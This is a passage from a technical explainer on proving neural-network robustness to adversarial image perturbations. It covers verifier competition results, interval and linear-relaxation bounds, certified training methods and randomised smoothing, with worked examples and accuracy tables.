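| Ladner and colleagues | Two vision transformers, CIFAR-10, limit 1/255, 200 selected images | 68,000 to 76,000 weights | 61.5% | 0% | 38.5% |

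For the fully connected MNIST network, the verifier settled every test image, so the network's true robust accuracy is 90.26%. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The convolutional network's true robust accuracy is between 92.79% and 95.79%, because the verifier could not settle some images within 20 minutes each.

The other two rows do not give robust accuracy in the usual sense. For the vision transformers, the test's designers removed every image that a simple method could prove safe and every image that a strong PGD attack, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, could break, which left 200 difficult images. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of them safe within 100 seconds each, so the PGD attack had failed on those because there was no harmful change to find. The other 77 may or may not be safe. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers warn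 that the test may not expose faulty proofs, because it contains hardly any images with known harmful changes. ACT also had ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

The text classifiers work on lists of 30 numbers, each list summarising a sentence. For each sentence, the designers generated rewordings with the same meaning, found the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and checked whether the classifier gave the right answer at every point in the box. It gave a wrong answer for at least one point in 61.3% of the boxes. Many points in a box may not correspond to any real sentence, so this figure could greatly overstate how often a rewording would fool the classifier.

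The competition also included a small object detector, trained adversarially with an added penalty called l1 regularisation. Verifiers had to determine whether at least one of its predicted boxes would still identify the same object after any allowed change. α,β-CROWN proved that at least one would in 66 of 72 cases and left the other six undecided.

#### Size matters less than the number of unstable neurons

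Adversarially trained networks are hard to verify partly because many of their neurons are unstable. In Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained convolutional network, an average of 546 of the 4,804 neurons were unstable for a given image, which allows about 10¹⁶⁴ combinations of on and off, though a single bound can rule out many of them at once. A network of the same design, trained with a provable bound, had only 121 unstable neurons. Verification took an average of 136 seconds per image for the first network and 3.5 seconds for the second. A third network had ten times as many neurons, 48,064, but only 312 were unstable, and verification took 46 seconds.

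A very large network can therefore be easy to verify if the allowed changes leave most of its neurons stable. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition had 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about it. But some of those statements concerned changes to a single pixel.

The networks that lead RobustBench are much harder to verify. WideResNet-70-16, for example, has about 3,500 times as many weights as the larger of the two vision transformers in the table. Its usual perturbation limit is also eight times as large, which makes more neurons unstable. The competition included no adversarially trained classifier of that size, so the figures reported for such networks still come from attacks.

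### "Not proved robust" and "proved not robust"

A successful attack shows that a model is not robust on an image, and a successful proof shows that it is. If an attack or a proof fails, the model may or may not be robust on that image. Zhao notes that a loose certificate may fail on a robust model. An image without a proof should therefore count as undecided unless someone has found a harmful change.

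Proved accuracy can fall far below true robust accuracy. For example, Xiao and colleagues ran Tjeng and colleagues' verifier on an adversarially trained MNIST network, with a perturbation limit of 0.1 and an hour for each image. It proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images. The average time was 2,970 seconds out of a possible 3,600, about what one would expect if the verifier had timed out on nearly all of the other 81 images.

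They then trained a similar network with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and removed the smallest weights. The verifier proved robustness for 89.13% of the test images with only two minutes for each, and clean accuracy was almost the same (98.99% vs. 99.17%). Fewer weights give the solver fewer variables to handle. Because the two networks are different, the comparison doesn't show the true robust accuracy of the original one. But it is much more likely that the verifier was too slow for that network than that the network was vulnerable on 81% of the images.

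Verifiers that rely on bounds alone can also guarantee much less robustness than a network has. For several MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest input change that causes a misclassification and compared it with the size these verifiers could guarantee was safe. Under the l-infinity measure, the best guarantee was less than half the true distance. At that ratio, a network that withstood changes of up to 0.1 would be proven robust only up to about 0.05.

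A verifier can even prove one network robust and fail on another that always gives the same answers. ReluSplitter, a method that supplied another of the competition's tests, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more unstable neurons. The rewritten network is just as robust, but a verifier may need far longer to prove it. Proved accuracy therefore depends on the network's structure, the verifier and the time limit, as well as on the network's behavior.

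Proving that a network is not robust is a separate task. If the attacker can see the network's weights, any successful attack is enough. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) consider the harder case in which the attacker can only submit inputs and read the answers. Existing attacks of this kind often work but aren't guaranteed to. The paper's method trains a substitute network to imitate the target near one image, attacks the substitute, and tries the result on the target. If this fails, it adds the failed example to the training data, shrinks the search area and repeats. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that, under certain assumptions about the substitute, the method finds a harmful change within a fixed number of rounds. If the target is robust on that image, no such change exists, so those assumptions cannot all hold.

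It is also easier for someone else to check a reported failure than a reported proof. Running the network on the harmful image is enough to confirm that it is not robust, and the competition's organisers do this for every reported failure. They treat a reported proof as wrong if another program produces a valid counterexample. Otherwise, people have to trust the verifier, which is complicated software that can have bugs or rounding errors.

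Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such case. Vibecheck, which came second and which its developers built largely with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to write out their proofs of robustness so that a separate program can check them.

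## Training networks so that their robustness can be proved

Verifiers can prove very little about most adversarially trained networks, even those that resist attacks well. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained two CIFAR-10 networks against PGD and ran a verifier on the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes for each. The network trained at 2/255 had 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier proved it robust on six images. The network trained at 8/255 had 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the verifier proved it robust on none.

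Certified training makes robustness easier to prove by training the network with a verifier that needs little compute. Its original form minimises the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Interval bound propagation

The verifier that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which groups led by Sven Gowal and Matthew Mirman brought into network training in 2018. IBP computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network under any allowed change to the image. It starts with the image, where a limit of 8/255 turns a colour value of 100 into the interval from 92 to 108, and then works through the network one layer at a time.

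A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants c. If the input intervals have centres μ and radii (half-widths) r, the output intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The radius formula assumes that every input shifts in the most harmful direction at once, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about linear classifiers.

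The output of a ReLU never falls when its input rises, so IBP only has to apply the ReLU to both ends of the interval:

$$[\,l,\;u\,] \;\rightarrow\; [\,\max(0,l),\;\max(0,u)\,].$$

At the last layer, IBP bounds the margins directly by subtracting each wrong class's weights from those of the correct class. De Palma and colleagues estimate that the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

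These bounds also give a loss for training. If m_k is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of class k, then

$$\text{interval loss} = \ln\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq y} e^{-m_k}\Big).$$

The interval loss is the cross-entropy computed from lower bounds on the margins instead of the actual margins. Cross-entropy rises as the margins fall, so the interval loss is never below the worst-case loss.

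#### Why the intervals are too wide

Interval bounds are valid but often loose, because IBP forgets how the numbers within a layer depend on one another. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical neurons, a and b, both equal to max(0, x − 0.7). Its margin is

$$\text{margin} = 1 - 4a + 4b.$$

The two neurons cancel, so the margin is always 1. But IBP computes only that x − 0.7 lies between −1.7 and 0.3, and that a and b each lie between 0 and 0.3. It then combines the highest a with the lowest b, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 1 − 1.2 + 0 = −0.2. No single x produces both values, but because the bound is negative, IBP can't prove that the network is robust.

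The error also builds up from layer to layer. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites earlier work that traces the looseness on trained networks to the "wrapping effect", in which each layer puts a new box around a set of values that is not box-shaped. For example, suppose u and v both lie between −1 and 1, and a layer replaces them with (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Applying this layer twice gives back u and v, but the intervals IBP computes grow by a factor of √2 each time. After 20 layers, the true range is still −1 to 1, but IBP returns −1,024 to 1,024.

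Training on the interval loss reduces this problem by changing the weights. In the two-neuron example, it would shrink the weights of −4 and 4 towards zero, which would raise the bound to 1 without changing any answer. In a real network, this training also shrinks weights that help classify images, so the network becomes easier to verify but less accurate.

The interval loss can be enormous before training starts. De Palma and colleagues found that the initial loss of an 18-layer residual network was more than 10¹⁰ times that of the shallower convolutional networks common in this field. Researchers therefore mostly use a seven-layer network with specially scaled starting weights, and gradually raise ε from zero to its final value during training.

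### Tighter bounds from straight lines

A linear relaxation keeps some of the information that intervals lose. It places each neuron's output between two straight lines, so that the bounds still depend on the neuron's input. For an unstable neuron, whose input z can be anywhere from a negative l to a positive u, the lines are

$$s\,z \;\le\; \max(0,z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l},$$

where the slope s can be any number from 0 to 1. The verifier substitutes these lines through the network until it has a bound in terms of the original input.

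In the two-neuron example, l = −1.7 and u = 0.3, so a is at most 0.15(x + 1) and b is at least s(x − 0.7). The margin is then at least

$$1 - 0.6\,(x+1) + 4s\,(x-0.7).$$

With s = 0, this is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.2, no better than the interval bound. With s = 0.15, the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.02 everywhere. If the weights were −3.8 and 3.8 instead of −4 and 4, the best lines would give a bound of 0.03, which would prove robustness, while intervals would give −0.14, which would not.

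Two well-known methods from 2018 use such relaxations. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter get their bounds from a linear program's dual, a second optimisation problem whose solutions bound the optimum of the first. CROWN, by Huan Zhang and others, passes linear bounds backwards through the network and is faster.

With the original weights of −4 and 4, no choice of lines improves on −0.02. At x = 0.7, the lines allow a to be 0.255 and b to be 0, although the two neurons are identical. Any method that relaxes neurons one at a time has this problem, which Hadi Salman and others called the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. They found that even the best relaxation of this kind did little to close the gap between proofs and attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. A verifier can avoid this problem by treating each neuron's on and off cases separately. This settles the example at once, but it takes too long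 to repeat for every image at every training step.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

In practice, the loosest upper bound has generally worked best for training, even though a tighter one is closer to the worst-case loss. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that retrains the main methods under the same conditions, cites a 2022 explanation by Nikola Jovanović and others. According to their work, tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous and very sensitive to the weights, which makes it hard to minimise by gradient descent.

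The choice of the slope s can make the bound jump. Suppose a method uses s = 0 when the negative part of a neuron's range is longer and s = 1 otherwise. If l is −1 and u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the neuron's lowest possible output under the relaxation drops from 0 to −1. A tiny change in the weights can therefore change the bound a lot, and the gradient does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds have no such jumps because both ends change continuously.

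Training with tighter bounds sometimes gives better results. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid method that uses intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds for the output. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was higher than IBP's at 2/255 (57.1% compared with 56.0%) but lower at 8/255 (32.6% compared with 35.3%).

Tuning also affects how the methods compare. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched automatically for each method's best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy, meaning those where no other setting of the method was better on both. At 2/255, this search improved CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost six points over the best published results. At 8/255, IBP and CROWN-IBP were among the best methods for anyone who wanted relatively high clean accuracy.

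### Combining attacks with bounds

Current methods train on a quantity between the loss under attack and the interval loss. This quantity is usually not an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value during training doesn't prove that the network is robust. A branch-and-bound verifier does that after training, using much tighter bounds than interval bound propagation. Training only has to produce a network whose robustness this verifier can prove.

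SABR, which Mark Niklas Müller and others proposed in 2023, propagates a box smaller than the full perturbation set. It first runs PGD to find a damaging change, then applies IBP to a box of radius λε near the attacked image, for some λ between 0 and 1. If necessary, it moves the box so that it stays inside the perturbation set. If ε is 8 steps, λ is 0.7 and the attack raised a colour value from 100 to 108, the box covers 96.8 to 108 instead of 92 to 108. The intervals start narrower and so grow less, and the box still includes the most harmful values that the attack found.

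Another way is to mix the two losses directly. MTL-IBP, from a 2024 paper by De Palma, Rudy Bunel and others, uses

$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{loss under attack} + \alpha\times\text{interval loss}.$$

The same paper defined a family of "expressive" losses. Such a loss equals the loss under attack when α is 0 and the interval loss when α is 1, and rises continuously in between. SABR belongs to this family, with λ in the role of α. So does Exp-IBP, which multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

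$$(\text{loss under attack})^{1-\alpha}\times(\text{interval loss})^{\alpha}.$$

With an attack loss of 0.31, an interval loss of 0.80 and an α of 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a combined loss of about 0.56 and Exp-IBP about 0.50. The difference matters more when the interval loss is huge. With an interval loss of 10,000, MTL-IBP would give about 5,000 and Exp-IBP about 56.

The best mixture depends strongly on the perturbation limit. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma used an α of 0.004 for MTL-IBP and a λ of 0.01 for SABR, so training was close to ordinary adversarial training. At 8/255, the values were 0.5 and 0.7. Larger perturbations make the intervals wider and leave more neurons unstable, so training must rely much more on the interval loss before a verifier can prove robustness.

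### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 also use distillation, training a student network to imitate the outputs or internal representations of an adversarially trained teacher. The teacher is more accurate than a certified network, with and without attacks. Distillation is meant to pass some of that accuracy to the student, while the interval loss keeps the student verifiable.

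De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the numbers in the last inner layer of the student and teacher networks. It penalises the student when its numbers for an attacked image, or the interval bounds on those numbers, are far from the teacher's numbers for the original image. Over six training runs at 2/255, the method raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, but certified accuracy barely changed.

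AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) present in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares the class probabilities instead:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\times\text{interval loss}.$$

Here δ is a change that PGD found by attacking the student. The first term is small when the student's probabilities for the attacked image match the teacher's for the original.

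Imitating the teacher's probabilities gives the student a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the student's score for "cat" should exceed its score for "dog" by ln 8, or about 2.1. The usual adversarial loss has no such target because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with the interval loss.

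They also showed that the student has to be trained on attacked images. Without the interval loss, a student trained to match the teacher only on clean images had 0.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while one trained to match it on attacked images had 41.6%. The teacher had 42.5%.

With the same teacher and settings at a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%. But the settings had been chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own version of CC-Dist came within one percentage point of AD-CERT.

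### How much accuracy a proof costs

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. All the networks have the same basic seven-layer design, which reaches 91.3% clean accuracy with ordinary training. EDAC is a stronger variant of adversarial training. The CC-Dist figures come from De Palma, the AD-CERT figures from Melis and colleagues, and the rest from Mao and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
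|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| Adversarial, EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0% | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6% | 57.3% | 57.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
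| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier proved none of the first ten test images safe within 1,000 seconds each, so nearly all the images are undecided. Mao and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, and the others with PGD and a verifier's own search for harmful changes. They consider the two tests about equally strong. The last two rows use AutoAttack.

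Certified training leaves much less uncertainty about a network's true robust accuracy. The AD-CERT network's robust accuracy at 8/255 must be between 35.8% and 36.7%, whereas tests of the EDAC network show only that its robust accuracy is at most 42.5%.

Compared with EDAC, certified training lowers clean accuracy by about 25 points and accuracy under attack by six points at 8/255. At 2/255, the losses are ten and four points, respectively. The gap to the RobustBench leader, which reaches 75.3% under AutoAttack at 8/255, is much larger. But that network is far bigger and was trained on many generated images, so certified training doesn't account for the whole difference.

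Training for provable robustness barely lowers clean accuracy on easier data. For MNIST digits with a limit of 0.1, AD-CERT reached 99.3% clean and 98.5% certified accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for ordinary training. Accuracy is low on harder data. CC-Dist had 28.6% clean and 14.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes and a limit of only 1/255. Training took about four days and verification about twelve days.

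Small differences between methods in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. AD-CERT's lead at 8/255 is less than one percentage point, and De Palma found that the average certified accuracy of CC-Dist was uncertain by about half a point even after six runs.

Researchers in this field also commonly choose their settings using results on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images instead, no method matched its earlier combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Each proof remains valid for its own image, but the percentages probably overstate how well a network would do on new images.

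### Why the gap remains

#### Over-regularisation

The best-supported explanation is that the interval loss restricts the network too much. Mao and colleagues measured this with "propagation tightness", the width of the best possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes. They calculated it for a simplified network that replaces each ReLU with a linear piece. A value near 1 means IBP is almost exact, which requires strong constraints on the weights.

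At small perturbation limits, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower propagation tightness consistently had higher certified accuracy, and the most accurate had tightness close to zero. The interval loss had therefore constrained the other networks more than was useful. Networks trained for large limits had much higher tightness overall, but its relation to certified accuracy was unclear, because networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in accuracy.

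Melis and colleagues reduced α, the weight on the interval loss, from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply. Too much weight on the interval loss therefore lowers all three kinds of accuracy, while too little leaves a network whose robustness the verifier can't prove.

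The restriction also shows in how many neurons a network uses. On CIFAR-10, Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training could activate more neurons when the perturbation limit was large, but none of the certified training methods could. Switching neurons off narrows the intervals but leaves the network with less capacity to tell classes apart.

#### Loose bounds

Loose bounds cause much of this pressure during training, but they account for little of the gap after training at 8/255. In the table, the certified networks' accuracy under attack is at most 1.4 points above their certified accuracy, so even a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by no more than 1.4 points.

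At 2/255, the difference is up to six points. More computing time might not settle many of these undecided images. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, each method's best combinations of accuracy stayed the same. The shorter limit reduced total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 from 1,311 hours to 208.

#### Limits on what intervals can certify

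*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* cites a 2020 proof that networks certified with intervals are universal approximators. This means that for any continuous function, some network approximates it closely and has interval bounds close to the function's true range. The paper also cites a 2022 result that interval-certified robustness has fundamental limits. Neither result establishes how accurate an interval-certified network could be on CIFAR-10, or whether training would find such a network.

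The experiments suggest a barrier at 8/255. Nearly all the methods in the table have a certified accuracy between 35% and 36%, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large limits has stalled. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST with a limit of 0.3. For 452 of the 10,000 test images, the verifier could not prove any of the six networks correct. If their failures had been independent, there would have been almost no such images.

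SortNet, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255, with 54.8% clean accuracy, so CIFAR-10 itself does not impose this barrier. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this size of change, but there is no proof. SortNet's advantage disappears at 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.9%, about eight points below AD-CERT's.

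### When certified training improves resistance to attacks

Certified training usually lowers accuracy under attack, but De Palma and colleagues found exceptions when they tuned it to raise that accuracy. They trained a seven-layer network for 160 epochs and averaged its accuracy under AutoAttack over five runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
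|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack with strong noise | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Five-step PGD | 37.3% | 18.2% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |
| Exp-IBP with the one-step attack | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| IBP alone | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |

At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP did better than ten-step PGD training without using any attack in training. At 16/255, the difference was within the margin of error, and at 8/255 IBP did much worse. On CIFAR-100, both forms of PGD training did better than certified training. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes.

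The gain at 24/255 has limited practical value. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is right 10% of the time under any attack, so 16.7% is not much better. Tuning for accuracy under attack at such large limits also lowered clean accuracy considerably.

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden collapse in robustness that can occur when training uses a one-step attack. De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with the plain one-step attack, FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD collapsed at both 8/255 and 24/255, but adding a term based on interval bounds prevented this. Narrow intervals limit how much the outputs can vary within the perturbation set, which tends to keep the loss closer to linear, so the one-step attack remains effective.

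The interval calculation adds noticeable time when the attack has only one step, so they also tried a cheaper penalty called ForwAbs. It multiplies the sizes of the weights through the layers and ignores the ReLUs:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda \times \text{sum of the entries of } |W_n|\cdots|W_2|\,|W_1|\,(2\varepsilon,\dots,2\varepsilon).$$

This product is an upper limit on the width of the output intervals, and computing it takes a single pass through the network. ForwAbs also prevented the collapse. Using the seven-layer network and the one-step attack with strong noise, it reached 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 24/255, close to the result for Exp-IBP.

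Adding interval bounds can also cause a collapse. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the residual network trained at 12/255 with the one-step attack and strong noise collapsed only when MTL-IBP was added. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the way MTL-IBP adds the two losses. In deep networks, the interval loss can be so large that a small α makes training unstable, while an even smaller α has almost no effect.

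## Guarantees from random noise and from bounded sensitivity

The verifiers used in certified training track a change in the input through every layer of a network, and their bounds tend to loosen as the network gets deeper. Randomised smoothing avoids this by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a vote, so the proof doesn't depend on the network's inner workings. Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid it by using layers that limit how fast the outputs can change. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes these as the two leading approaches to proving robustness to l2-bounded changes.

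### A vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier. To classify an image, it adds random noise to every colour value, records the base classifier's answer, and repeats this with fresh noise. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the base classifier is most likely to give. (Kaur and colleagues found perceptually aligned gradients in a classifier of this kind.)

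Earlier researchers had proved that such a vote resists small changes, but their guarantees were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote alone can guarantee. If the base classifier gives the winning class with probability p, and p is above one half, then no change with an l2 size below

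$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

alters the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this calculation. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With the same noise, a probability of 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16, and 0.6 gives only 0.13.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. A tiny change may still fool the base classifier when it sees the image without noise.

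The base classifier has to recognise noisy images, which ordinary training does not teach, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same vote but hides more detail. On ImageNet, σ = 0.25 gave 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3, σ = 1.0 did better, with 12% certified accuracy, but its clean accuracy was 44%.

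### Why the guarantee holds

An attack that moves the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Suppose the base classifier labels 90% of the original noisy copies "cat". The proof gives the lowest value that share could take after the move, whatever the base classifier is.

The worst case is a base classifier with a flat decision boundary at right angles to the move, because every step then takes the cloud straight towards the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other boundary does worse, using an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. With 90% of the cloud on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre. After a move of size d, the share on the "cat" side is

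$$\Phi\big(1.28 - d/\sigma\big).$$

With σ at 0.5, a move of 0.4 leaves "cat" with at least 68% of the votes. A move of 0.64 puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary, where the share is 50%, so any smaller move leaves "cat" with a majority.

Improving the formula requires knowing more about the base classifier, because the worst case it assumes is a classifier that could exist. But a real network's decision boundary usually differs from the worst-case one, so the smoothed classifier may withstand larger changes than the certificate covers.

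### What the sampling leaves uncertain

For a neural network, nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound on p that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula for the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

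If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the answer "cat", the lower bound on p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. Sampling therefore costs little in a case like this one, but it caps the largest radii. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only

$$0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993,$$

and Φ⁻¹ of that number is about 3.8. No certificate can then exceed 3.8σ, which is 0.95 when σ is 0.25. Ten times as many copies would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ.

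Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which allows an average of up to ten false certificates in a test on 10,000 images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, consider even this rate too high for security-critical uses.

In everyday use, a smoothed classifier can answer with far fewer copies, but it abstains if the vote is too close. In one of Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, the classifier took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, classified 65% of the images correctly, and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can make the classifier abstain by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied, though the change can't make another class the true winner.

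Certifying an image takes much longer than classifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 64 days on one processor. According to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, researchers typically test only about 1% of them.

### Converting between l2 and l-infinity limits

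Normal noise is equally strong in every direction, so the certificate covers a ball measured in l2 distance. Most results for adversarial training use an l-infinity limit instead. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the l2 size of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 1.74.$$

An l2 certificate covers every change within the l-infinity limit of 8/255 only if its radius is at least 1.74. Dividing an l2 radius by √3,072, which is about 55.4, gives the largest l-infinity limit it fully covers. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 therefore covers every l-infinity change of up to 2.3/255.

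The difference is greater for larger images. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so a change of 4/255 to each of them has an l2 size of about 6.1. An l2 radius of 1 covers l-infinity changes only up to about 0.66/255, which is less than one step of the original colour scale.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

Training on random noise prepares the base classifier for typical noisy images, but the size of the certificate also depends on how decisively it votes. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used adversarial training to improve the vote. Their attack looks for a change that lowers the average probability of the correct class over many noisy copies:

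$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[\,p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta+u)\,\big],$$

where u is the noise and p_θ is the probability the base classifier gives to the correct class y.

The order of the average and the logarithm matters. An earlier attack had maximised the average loss over the noisy copies, and had not worked well. Suppose one change to the image leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 on two noisy copies, while a second change leaves it with 0.3 on both. The average loss is 2.36 for the first change and 1.20 for the second, so the earlier attack would select the first. But the second does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because the average probability is 0.3, compared with 0.455 for the first.

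In training, PGD or a similar attack takes up to ten steps and estimates the average from one to eight noisy copies of the image. The weight update then uses noisy copies of the attacked image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best classifier at each radius.

| Training of the base classifier | l2 radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 7% |
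| Attacks on the smoothed classifier | 73% | 58% | 38% | 18% |
| The same, with ImageNet pre-training and extra unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 18% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at a radius of 2. Clean accuracy sometimes fell slightly at the same noise level. A larger attack limit during training raised certified accuracy at large radii and lowered it at small ones, much as adding noise does.

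The certificate comes from a vote over fresh noisy copies after training, so it doesn't depend on the attack used in training. But certified accuracy was noticeably lower at every radius when Salman and colleagues trained with standard attacks on the base classifier instead of attacks on the smoothed one.

On CIFAR-10, the new classifiers' certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy Cohen and colleagues' classifiers kept under attack at the same radii. Apart from the small uncertainty due to sampling, this shows that the new classifiers were more robust, not just easier to prove robust.

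### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

Another way to get a decisive vote is to remove the noise before classifying the image. This method, called denoised smoothing, uses a denoiser followed by an ordinary image classifier as the base classifier. The guarantee still holds because it applies to any base classifier.

The denoisers that researchers first built for this purpose weren't very good. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced them with an existing diffusion model and made no changes to either the diffusion model or the classifier. A diffusion model expects a certain mixture of image and noise at each of its steps, in which the image is multiplied by √α and the noise has variance 1 − α. The method finds the step at which

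$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

multiplies the noisy copy by √α, and asks the model for its estimate of the original image. If σ is 0.5 on the model's own colour scale, for instance, α is 0.8.

A single denoising step worked better here than the usual hundreds. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the model already has all the available information about the image at the first step, and that each later step adds a little noise, which can only destroy some of that information. A single step is also much faster, which matters because every certificate needs thousands of noisy copies.

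On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method and 33% for the original version of denoised smoothing. The advantage disappeared at larger radii, and at a radius of 3 they reached 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. With heavy noise, the denoiser has to fill in more of the image, and the classifier was not trained on the denoiser's errors.

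Later work has tried to fix this in several ways:

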